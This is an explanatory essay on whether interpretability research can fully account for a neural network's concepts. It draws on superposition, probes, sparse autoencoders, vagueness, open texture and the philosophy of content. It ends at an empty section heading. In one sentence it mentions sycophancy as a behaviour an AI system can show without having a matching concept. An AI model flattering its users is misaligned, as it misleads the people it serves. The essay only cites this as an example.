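# Can Interpretability Give a Complete Account of a Neural Network's Concepts?

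## What would a complete account of a network's concepts be?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. The designers choose the procedure and the data but not what the network learns, and nobody can tell what it has learned just by looking at the weights. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. One part of it, mechanistic interpretability, studies the numbers a network computes between input and output, and much of this work consists of finding units that seem to stand for concepts. The best-known example is a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in a language model in 2024. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recount that manipulating this unit produced a chatbot that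 mentioned the bridge in every response.

Researchers make such discoveries one at a time. A complete account would cover every concept the network has and everywhere each one applies. Whether these discoveries could ever add up to one depends on what these units are and on what "complete" means. The word has at least three senses.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer has many neurons, and each neuron computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. For each input, a layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space called the activation space.

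A single neuron usually doesn't stand for one concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they now mostly study directions instead. A direction assigns a fixed number to each neuron. To measure how strongly an input's activations point along it, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its number and adds up the results (the dot product). The idea that concepts correspond to directions is an assumption. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) rate it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including concepts that seem to lie along curved surfaces.

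Directions have a major advantage over neurons because there are more of them. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three or five if some overlap is tolerable. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the name superposition to storing more features than there are dimensions, and pointed out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

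*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand, in which a network with two neurons stores three colours. It gives red the direction (1, 0), green (−½, 0.87) and blue (−½, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The activations are the sum of the directions of the colours present. To read the colours back, one takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU.

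| Colours present | Activations | Dot products (red, green, blue) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single colour is recovered perfectly, and two together are recovered as the right colours at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so white has the same representation as black. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can then tell white from black.

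Superposition is therefore useful when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. It is still a hypothesis that large language models do the same, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. But if the hypothesis is right, the number of neurons in a network gives no useful upper limit on the number of its concepts.

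### Probes and sparse autoencoders

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to study a network. A researcher can start from a human concept and look for the part of the network that represents it, or break the network into parts first and then ask what each part does.

The usual tool for the first route is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen concept from activations. To build one for horns, a researcher runs photographs of animals with and without horns through the network, records the activations $h$, and fits numbers $w$ and $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the horned animals and negative for the others. The researcher then tests the probe on photographs that were not used in the fitting. A high score means that a simple formula can extract the information from the activations, but the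 network may not use that information, which could be left over from earlier processing. One way to check is to subtract the activations' component along $w$ and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe two concepts stored on a single number, where one pushes it up and the other pushes it down. A linear probe can never explain more than half the variation in either concept, however rare they are. But when the concepts seldom occur together, two ReLUs, one for positive values and one for negative, recover both almost perfectly. A more basic problem for a full inventory is that probes can detect only the concepts somebody thought to look for.

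The sparse autoencoder (SAE) belongs to the second route. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features chosen out of a large set. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

The encoder turns the activations $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, one for each feature, most of them zero. The decoder turns the list back into activations. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, each scaled by its feature's value in $z$. (The $b$ terms are constant offsets.) Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

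$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The part of the activations that the trained SAE fails to rebuild is its reconstruction error. The second term is the sum of the feature values times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks, so every active feature increases the loss.

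The second term is needed because different descriptions can score equally well on the first. In the colour example, the activations (⅓, 0) could come from a dark red, with red at ⅓ and green and blue at 0, or from a salmon pink, with red at 1 and green and blue at ⅔ each. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations exactly, but the penalty is $\lambda/3$ for dark red and $7\lambda/3$ for salmon, so training favours dark red. If the input was salmon, the SAE's description is wrong even though its reconstruction error is zero. Sparsity is an assumption about the network that the researcher builds into the method.

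The penalty has the side effect of shrinking feature values below their true size, so some newer versions drop it and keep only the $k$ largest values. The set of features that one SAE learns is its dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size too. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion sets of activations.

### Concept, feature and label

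An SAE produces a numbered set of unnamed directions, or features. To name one, researchers typically give a language model some texts on which the feature is strongly active and some on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. Peng and colleagues describe the usual test of the answer, in which a model marks whether each text contains the proposed concept and the researcher checks how well the marks agree with the feature's values.

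So there are three things to keep apart. A concept is whatever a network uses to treat a range of inputs as alike. A feature is a unit, usually a direction, that a method extracts and proposes as the carrier of a concept. A label is the wording that a person or a model attaches to the feature. (Usage in the field is unsettled. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), for one, reserves "feature" for the network's own concept and calls the SAE's unit a "latent".)

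A feature's label can be wrong even when the feature is a good detector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes an SAE feature that picked out Italian things almost without error, scoring 0.989 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

Features also don't always correspond to concepts. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) imagine a unit that is active for both tigers and cars. The unit might represent a single grouping that people have no word for, even though it looks to a human observer like two concepts. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary. A system can also display a behaviour without having the matching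 concept. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of sycophancy.

A concept also doesn't need a human name. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to add on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, using a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. The researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, raises the possibility that where people see an aeroplane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions could fit every photograph in a collection of airfields and hangars, but only the second would fit a photograph of steel ducting.

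The two differ in their extension, the set of all cases to which a concept applies, including those not yet encountered. Besides sorting cases, a concept has a functional role, which Freiesleben (2023) adds in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. On this account, part of a model represents a concept only if it is active on the concept's instances and removing it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

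### Three senses of "complete"

Räz's running example is a network that sorts pictures of cats, dogs and cows. Shrink it until it receives only four facts about an animal, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether it has horns, has hooves, purrs or barks. Inside, it computes two numbers:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{horns} + \text{hooves}), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{purrs} - \text{barks})$$

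It then gives "cow" a score of $2A$, "cat" a score of $B$ and "dog" a constant score of ½, and picks the animal with the highest score. Of the sixteen possible inputs, $A$ is active on the twelve that include horns or hooves, and $B$ is active on the four where the animal purrs and does not bark.

A complete list names every concept the network has. This network has only two, so "farmyard parts" and "purring" make a complete list. But readers can't tell from the list what happens with an animal that both purrs and barks. The label "purring" suggests that the second concept applies, but $B$ is zero. Someone could write a better label, but only after checking that input.

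An account with complete extent specifies which inputs each of its concepts applies to, including untested inputs. A researcher could find the exact extension of $A$ by checking all sixteen inputs and recording the twelve it applies to. But if the researcher never noticed $B$, they would not know why the network tells cats from dogs.

Even together, the list and the extents do not give a complete computation, an account that reproduces everything the network does. A horned animal that purrs falls under both concepts, and the network classifies it as a cow because the cow score includes a factor of 2, which appears in neither the list nor the extents. A complete computation without the list or the extents is easy to produce, since a copy of the weights reproduces all sixteen answers without naming a concept or grouping any inputs. The concepts are visible at a glance in a network this small,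 but not in one with billions of weights.

Size also changes the problem of extent. There are more than $10^{362{,}000}$ possible colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colours. That is too many to tabulate, so an account of extent has to be a rule that also covers untested cases. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a unit that "separates" a concept, matching it on the available data, from one that "approximates" it, nearly matching it across the whole space. A unit can separate a concept and still include large regions from which no data came.

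Writers mean different things by complete or full understanding. Räz discusses a method in which a set of concepts is complete if it keeps all the information relevant to the network's predictions. This is closest to complete computation, though Räz adds that the method gives little control over whether the concepts mean anything. For Sharkey and colleagues, we understand a network when knowing its mechanisms lets us predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", which requires something like complete extents. The goal of the research programme that Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability is a transparent, predictive theory of a model's internal algorithms, which requires a complete list, complete extents and complete computation. The claim that a large enough dictionary describes the whole model is mainly about the list, while a plan to check every feature for danger depends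 on both the list and the extents.

A network's weights already specify its computation completely. Interpretability would also have to identify every concept in the network and determine which inputs each one covers, including inputs that nobody has tried. Could researchers ever know that they had done either for a large network? The second task presupposes that each concept covers a definite set of inputs.

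## Do concepts have sharp boundaries?

The logician Gottlob Frege thought that a concept must have a sharp boundary. In 1903, as Ben-Yami recounts in *Vagueness and Family Resemblance* (2015), he compared a concept to a region on a plane and argued that an area that fades into its surroundings isn't really a region. If he was right, each of a network's concepts divides all possible inputs into two groups, and an account with complete extent has to state where the boundary lies. Later philosophers and psychologists have argued that many concepts have blurred boundaries, and that some have no boundary at all for kinds of cases nobody has thought about.

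### Definitions, family resemblances and prototypes

Frege's demand fits the classical view, on which every complex concept has a definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, the definition gives conditions that are individually necessary (everything under the concept meets each one) and jointly sufficient (anything that meets them all falls under the concept). The conditions hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of defining a bachelor as an unmarried, eligible, male human. One sentence could state the complete extent of such a concept, but the sentence would be only as sharp as its terms, and "eligible" is not very sharp.

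Ludwig Wittgenstein attacked the classical view in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with the example of games. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall has neither, and patience has no competing players. He found no feature common to all games, only overlapping similarities, like those in build, gait and eye colour among members of a family. He called this "family resemblance".

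One could still define "game" by joining all the resemblances with "or". Wittgenstein dismissed this as playing with words, but a network can work this way. In the small animal-sorting network described earlier, the unit $A = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{horns} + \text{hooves})$ is active for an animal with horns but no hooves and for one with hooves but no horns, even though the two may share none of the four features. Yet $A$ is either active or inactive on each of the sixteen possible inputs. So a concept can work by family resemblance and still have a sharp boundary. Ben-Yami also allows that mathematicians could fix the limits of "number" rigidly and the concept would still cover a family of cases.

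Wittgenstein also claimed that people use "game" without fixed boundaries. He said we don't know the boundaries "because none have been drawn", and that someone who draws one for a special purpose has made a new, related concept. Frege objected that a region with blurred boundaries is not a region, which Wittgenstein took to mean that we couldn't do anything with it. But telling someone "Stand roughly there" while pointing works well.

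Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, measured family resemblance by asking 400 students to list the attributes of things such as chairs, trucks and carrots. They used six categories of 20 items, and 20 students described each item. Four of the categories had a single attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Most of these shared attributes also applied to things outside the category. People eat every fruit, for example, but they also eat bread. Items that shared more attributes with the rest of their category tended to be those people had rated as better examples of it. For furniture, people rated chair the best example and telephone the worst.

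Prototype theory builds on such results. It holds that a concept is organised around its clearest cases, and that other things belong to it more or less well. *Natural categories* (1978) found a similar pattern when thirty students gave yes-or-no judgements on 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but on intermediate cases such as bookends they disagreed with each other, and often with their own earlier answers.

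Ratings of typicality alone don't show that membership comes in degrees. Ben-Yami points out that 4 seems a more typical even number than 17,101,962, although both are simply even. Unit $A$ also combines a graded response with a sharp boundary. Its value is 2 for an animal with horns and hooves and 1 for an animal with only one of them, but both animals are in its extension. So a feature's weak response to some inputs doesn't by itself show that they are only partly members of its concept. They may be full members that are poor examples. The students' wavering over bookends is better evidence for blurred membership, because they were judging membership itself. It isn't conclusive, though, since people also waver over questions that have a definite answer.

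### Vagueness and the hidden line

Some people are clearly bald and some clearly aren't. In between are borderline cases, and as Varzi (2003) notes in *Vagueness*, nothing in our concept or our use of the word picks out an exact number of hairs. Philosophers call a term vague if it has such cases. Vagueness leads to an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates with childhood:

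1. A one-day-old human being is a child.
2. If a human being is a child at $n$ days old, then that human being is still a child at $n + 1$ days old.
3. Therefore a human being who is 36,500 days old is a child.

The conclusion is false, since nobody is a child at about a hundred years old, and the first premise is true. That leaves the second premise to reject. But in classical logic, rejecting it means accepting that, for some number $n$, a person is a child on day $n$ but not on day $n + 1$.

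Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, defends the epistemicist view that vague words have sharp boundaries which speakers cannot locate. On this view, removing one particular grain of sand turns a heap into something else, and we can never know which grain it is. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says epistemicists must make it credible that such cut-offs exist and explain why we can't find them. Epistemicists defend the cut-offs by arguing that rival theories have to give up part of classical logic. They explain our ignorance by appealing to a margin for error. If people had used "heap" very slightly differently, the line would have been one grain further along, and nobody would have noticed. So even somebody who named the right grain would be guessing. It is harder to explain how people's loose use of the word could have fixed one exact grain.

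If the epistemicists are right, every vague concept has a complete extent, but no human could write it down. Philosophers who think that borderline cases have no answer would want the account to include them as a third group. But it is also unclear where the borderline cases begin and end, as with twilight between day and night, so an account with three groups has two blurred boundaries instead of one.

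The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases that are borderline only relative to a method from those that no possible inquiry could settle. For example, a boy may look borderline obese until his mother calculates his body mass index. Similarly, when an input's probe score is close to zero, another interpretability method may give a clear answer.

Networks can have sharp boundaries that are easy to find. Suppose a unit takes a person's age in days, $n$, and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(6575 - n)$. It is active through day 6,574 and zero after that, so the second premise of the paradox, read as a claim about when the unit is active, fails at $n = 6574$. The epistemicist's margin for error depends on our not knowing exactly how usage fixes a boundary, but the weights show exactly how this one is fixed.

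But that line may not be the boundary of the network's concept of a child, even though the unit gives an exact value for every input. The unit's value is 1 on day 6,574 and over 6,500 for a newborn baby. If later layers respond only to values in the thousands, the edge at zero makes no difference to what the network does. If their response rises smoothly with the value, no particular day marks a boundary.

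### Open texture

Baldness is vague, and we can all foresee its borderline cases because we know that people lose their hair gradually. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had worked with Wittgenstein, described cases that nobody foresees. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his main example at length. Suppose I say that there is a cat next door, and I go and see it. I could stroke it and make it purr. If it later grew to a gigantic size, or could be revived after dying, should I call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties? Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle this, because nobody ever had to deal with such an animal. Waismann concluded that "most of our empirical concepts are not delimited in all possible directions", and called this open texture.

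Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture. If "tall" is too vague for some purpose, people can agree that it means at least 1.835 metres. They can't do the same for every strange cat, because they don't know which ones to make rules about. Even a precise concept can have this kind of gap. The word "mother" worked well while the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. When technology separated these roles, past use of the word didn't determine which woman was the "real" mother.

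Ben-Yami explains the difference with an example from Wittgenstein. The rules of tennis don't limit how high a player may throw the ball. Height has never been a factor in the game, so there is no range of doubtful heights between a metre, clearly allowed, and a hundred metres, clearly forbidden. If height became a factor, the players would have to invent a rule.

Shapiro and Roberts read open texture as a claim about meaning. They define a predicate $P$ as having open texture if there could be an object $a$ for which neither the established use of $P$ nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether $P$ applies. They suggest that many such cases arise when something speakers took for granted turns out to be false, for example that cats don't grow to gigantic sizes. A community can respond by deciding the new case one way or the other, by letting the word take on two senses, or by coining new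 terms, such as "gestational mother". Each response changes the concept, and further gaps can remain.

Words for natural kinds may be an exception. On a view that goes back to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the stuff we call gold, so science can discover the boundary even if no speaker knows it. Waismann nevertheless used gold as an example of open texture, asking what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts don't take a side on whether nature has the divisions that the Putnam and Kripke view requires, but they note that the view works only in worlds sufficiently like ours.

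The cat example raises two different doubts, and Waismann moves between them. One is whether I can ever be certain that the animal next door is a cat, since it might do something surprising tomorrow. The other is whether there would be a fact of the matter even if I knew everything about the animal. Ben-Yami's *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) criticises Waismann for not properly separating such epistemic and semantic points, and recommends following Wittgenstein's more precise treatment. The two are easy to confuse. Margalit's *Open Texture*, for example, summarises Waismann as arguing that no rules can settle every application of an empirical term because we cannot envisage every possible situation.

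That inference needs a further premise. Nobody can envisage every whole number, yet each one is either even or not. Waismann himself exempted mathematics from open texture. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) describes Waismann's example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. We can't verify the conjecture by checking every number, but this doesn't mean that the concept of a number has gaps.

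Ben-Yami's distinction matters for networks because a researcher can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. This limit shows only that the researcher doesn't know how the network's concepts apply to the rest. To establish open texture, one would have to show that nothing about the network settles those cases either. If some cases are open in this stronger sense, an account has no answer about them to report. The best possible account would mark them as undecided, but nobody could list them all in advance, because they include kinds of case that nobody has imagined.

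### Concepts as regions in a language model

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, gives an account of a network's concepts close to the classical view. It builds on Formal Concept Analysis, a mathematical theory that starts from a table of objects and yes-or-no attributes. Suppose the table contains a dove, which flies, a wolf, which hunts, and an eagle, which does both. A formal concept pairs a set of objects (its extent) with a set of attributes (its intent). The extent contains exactly the objects that have all those attributes, and the intent contains exactly the attributes that all those objects share. One concept in this table pairs {dove, eagle} with {flies}, and another pairs {eagle} with {flies, hunts}. The second falls under the first because {dove, eagle} contains {eagle}, or equivalently because {flies, hunts} contains {flies}. The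 concepts of any such table form a lattice, which means that any two of them have a most general concept below both (their meet) and a most specific concept above both (their join).

Xiong carries this over to activation space. Each attribute $m$ gets a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and an object with activations $v$ has the attribute if $v \cdot d_m \geq \tau_m$. The points that satisfy this inequality fill everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is called a half-space. A concept with the set of attributes $Y$ is the region where all its half-spaces overlap:

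$$R(Y) = \{\, v : v \cdot d_m \geq \tau_m \ \text{for every } m \in Y \,\}$$

"Bird of prey", for instance, might be the overlap of the half-spaces for flying and hunting. Each attribute is necessary and the two together are sufficient, as in a classical definition.

Real activations don't separate so cleanly, so Xiong also defines a softer kind of inclusion. Each concept $C$ gets a profile $\pi_C$, which lists its average dot product with every attribute direction, scaled so that the squares add up to 1. The degree to which $A$ falls under $B$ is then

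$$\mathrm{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\, \sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ and $\phi(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$. The formula is a weighted average of how strongly $A$ has each attribute, and the attributes that are strong in $B$ get the most weight.

Suppose there are two attributes, flying and hunting, and the profile of "bird" is (1, 0) and that of "eagle" is (0.8, 0.6). The score for eagles being birds is 0.67, which is correctly higher than the 0.62 for birds being eagles. But the score for birds being birds is only 0.65, whereas a set always includes itself completely. The scaling keeps all scores between 0.27 and 0.73. Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn these scores into yes-or-no answers.

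Xiong's experiments used five parts of WordNet, a database that arranges English words into hierarchies. The parts cover animals, plants, food, events and cognition, and the animal part has 7,342 objects. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so the language model GPT-4o proposed them (100 for animals, such as "can fly") and marked each object yes or no for each attribute. Xiong then fitted a linear probe for each attribute to the activations of three language models, and put the threshold halfway between the averages of the yes group and the no group.

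For Google's Gemma-7B, this method recovered the table of animal attributes with an F1 score of 83.2%. (F1 combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true cases found.) Random directions scored about 45%. Scores were lower for abstract words, at 70% to 75% for events and cognition across the three models. The best score for predicting which concepts fall under which was 77.1%, for animals in Llama 3.1 8B. The method beat a simpler one based on averages in every case except plants in Mistral-7B, where it scored 57.1% against 60.5%.

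The results for combined concepts are more mixed. The join of "dog" and "wolf" gave sensible generalisations such as "predator" and "canine". The meet of "horse" and "zebra" should contain only things that are both, but the top results were "horse", "pony" and "stallion". The definition may partly explain this, because the soft version of the meet takes the lower of the two concepts' values on each attribute, whereas something that belongs to both concepts should have all the attributes of each.

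### Are the sharp edges in the network?

Xiong's central theorem is that thresholded directions yield a concept lattice. The theorem is true but isn't evidence about language models, because every table of yeses and noes yields a lattice. The proof turns the activations into such a table and then uses standard Formal Concept Analysis. To make the table, the researcher converts each dot product into a probability and picks a level $\delta$ above which the answer counts as yes. An eagle with a probability of 0.7 for hunting counts as a hunter at $\delta = 0.6$ but not at $\delta = 0.8$. Xiong acknowledges in the appendix that raising $\delta$ removes yeses from the table and gives a different lattice, usually a coarser one. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one level over another.

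The thresholds have a similar origin. GPT-4o's labels were already sharp, since it had to answer yes or no even for doubtful cases. Researchers can also calculate a midpoint between the averages of any two groups, even if the network treats both sides the same way. The high scores are a real finding about the models, but like any probe's score, they measure what a simple formula can extract. Classifying WordNet entries can't show that the network itself has a sharp boundary. To show that, a researcher would have to move activations gradually across the threshold and find an abrupt change in what the network does next.

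A smooth curve, like a sharp threshold, can be more precise than the concept it represents. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* plots "tall" both as a step at a fixed height and as an S-shaped curve centred on 180 centimetres with a spread of 5. On the curve, a man of 185 centimetres is tall to degree 0.84, which is more precise than ordinary use of the word. A curve through a network's activations likewise has an exact midpoint and steepness, and these may come from the fit. *Philosophical Investigations* describes a similar difficulty in drawing a sharp picture of a blurred one. Several sharp rectangles could correspond to a blurred red one, and if the colours merge completely, a circle or a heart would do just as well.

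Half-spaces are also unbounded. Xiong fitted the directions to ordinary animals, plants and foods, but every point in activation space, including points far from anything in WordNet, falls either inside or outside each resulting region. The model of the concept therefore has no open texture, even if the network's own concept does.

Suppose a network has a feature labelled "cat", and somebody shows it a film of Waismann's gigantic cat. The network will compute a value for the feature, as it does for every input. But if the value is high, there may be no answer to whether the network is right, because the meaning of the English word "cat" may not determine whether this animal is one. The researcher could drop the English label and count as a cat, for this network, whatever activates the feature. That would settle every case, but it would also make mistakes impossible, since a dog in poor light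 that activated the feature would be one of the network's "cats". Calling the dog a mistake requires some fact about which inputs the network's concept is supposed to cover, and Kripke's sceptical argument about rules challenges the idea that past behaviour or inner workings could supply such a fact.

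## Do a network's weights settle where its concepts apply?

Once training is over, a network's weights normally stay as they are, and the network is a fixed mathematical function. This gives a simple argument that its concepts have definite extents. Take a feature whose value on an input $x$ is $f(x)$, and choose a threshold $t$, such as zero. The weights and the feature's direction determine $f(x)$ for every possible input, so they also determine the set

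$$E = \{\, x : f(x) > t \,\}$$

Every possible photograph is either in $E$ or not, including photographs nobody has taken, such as one of Waismann's gigantic cat. (Rounding varies slightly between computers, but this matters only for inputs whose values are extremely close to $t$.) Nobody could list all of $E$ for a large network, but anyone with the weights can check whether a given input belongs to it.

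The argument is sound as far as activity is concerned. But if a dog in poor light can activate a "cat" feature by mistake, then $E$ isn't the concept's extension, and something has to determine which activations are mistakes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the internal activity that carries it, from its content, which is what it represents. The weights determine when the vehicle is active, but it is less clear that they determine the content.

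### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the example. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

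$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In Kripke's example, plus and quus give the same answer for every sum you have done before, but quus gives 5 for 68 + 57. If you meant quus by "plus", you should have answered 5. Kripke called this suggestion "absolutely wild", but he thought that if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. He let you use complete knowledge of your own mind and behaviour to look for that fact. A researcher who has a network's weights and can record all its activations is in a similar position.

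If you reply that you learned a rule in words, such as "put the two heaps together and count them", the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count", since your past counting also fits some deviant meaning.

A more promising reply appeals to dispositions, or how you would answer if asked. On this view, you meant plus because you were already disposed to answer 125. For a network, this is the argument from fixed weights again. The evidence is better than it is for people, because a researcher can run the sum and rule out quus if the network outputs 125.

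One of Kripke's objections is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus on every sum you could do and differ on the rest. Networks also have a longest possible input. If a network accepts numbers of up to 1,000 digits, its weights don't determine an answer for numbers of 2,000 digits. This is a problem for the claim that the network has learned addition, which covers all numbers. But the weights still determine, for each of the network's finitely many possible inputs, whether it activates a feature.

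The objection about error is harder to answer. Suppose the network outputs 1,015 for 968 + 57, as if it had dropped a carry. The sum is 1,025, so we want to call this a mistake. But if the network's rule is whatever it is disposed to do, then 1,015 is the correct value of a different function, which the network computes perfectly. Dispositions only describe what a speaker will do, and Kripke argued that meaning something also bears on what the speaker should do. Many philosophers reject that claim if it means that words create obligations. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, almost all of them accept that a meaningful expression applies correctly to some things and incorrectly to others, and the objection needs only this weaker claim.

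Defining the rule by what the network would do without its faults is circular, because identifying the faults requires a rule. Removing a few neurons might make the network output 1,025, while removing others might make it output 1,005. Only someone who already took addition as the standard would have a reason to call the first group the fault.

### Horses and dim cows

The same difficulty arises for a feature that detects things. Suppose a feature is active on photographs of horses and also on photographs of cows in poor light. It may mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it may mean "horse or dimly lit cow" and never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, which is closely associated with Jerry Fodor. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* explains that it arises for any theory on which a symbol means whatever causes it. Since dimly lit cows cause the symbol, such a theory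 has to include them in the symbol's extension, which makes error impossible.

This affects how researchers score labels. Suppose the feature is active on 1,000 photographs, of which 950 show horses and 50 show dim cows. Its specificity is 95% under the label "horse" and 100% under "horse or dim cow". Adding alternatives to a label can always raise its specificity to 100%, so a perfect score doesn't show that the label is right.

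Things outside a symbol's extension can also cause it to occur without any error. Boghossian's example is a thought about one animal that leads to a thought about another. Similarly, a language model's horse feature might be active on a passage about saddles and stables because horses are relevant to what comes next. A researcher who checks only whether the passage mentions a horse would count this as an error.

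We also have to choose how far back along the chain of causes to look for what a feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a dog, which reflects a pattern of light, which forms an image on the retina, which causes brain activity. The brain activity might represent any of these. An image network receives only pixels. If one of its features represents a pattern of pixels, the weights might well settle the feature's extension. If it represents horses, the weights alone can't, because a photograph of a horse and one of a very good statue of a horse could have exactly the same pixels.

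Fodor's solution was that the mistaken links depend on the correct one. Dim cows activate the symbol only because horses do, whereas horses would still activate it if dim cows stopped. Researchers could try to test this by retraining one copy of a network until the feature ignored dim cows and another until it ignored horses, then checking whether the other response remained in each. With enough training, they could probably produce both a version that responds only to horses and one that responds only to dim cows. Fodor's theory then requires the first to be nearer to the original network than the second. But one could measure nearness by the change in the weights, the amount of retraining or the change in behaviour, and these measures might rank the two versions differently.

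Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory, like its rivals, ends up needing a situation in which only the right things cause the symbol, and doubts that anyone can describe one without assuming what the symbol means. Philosophers still disagree about how much such theories achieved. The philosophy blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation in which three philosophers connected with Rutgers University held that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem, while the post's author thought the theories had made important progress.

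### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. O. Quine found a kind of indeterminacy that no test case could remove. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) emphasises that these candidates apply on exactly the same occasions, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage. According to EBSCO's *Word and Object by Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine's general thesis is that two ways of translating a language can both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say without being equivalent. So even if researchers knew a network's response to every input, they might still have several ways to translate its concepts into English.

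Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares Quine's linguist with a researcher studying an image classifier that labelled snowy landscapes as wolves, because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. But the wolf case is easier than Quine's. Photographs of wolves on grass and of snow without wolves would show whether the classifier responds to wolves or to snow, whereas no photograph could distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts.

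If the aim is to specify the inputs a feature covers, it doesn't matter which of these the feature represents, because the inputs are the same. Quine's argument therefore threatens the names in a complete list more than it threatens complete extents. Soames counts Quine's theses among the most influential in recent philosophy but notes that they are by no means universally accepted.

### What could make a response a mistake?

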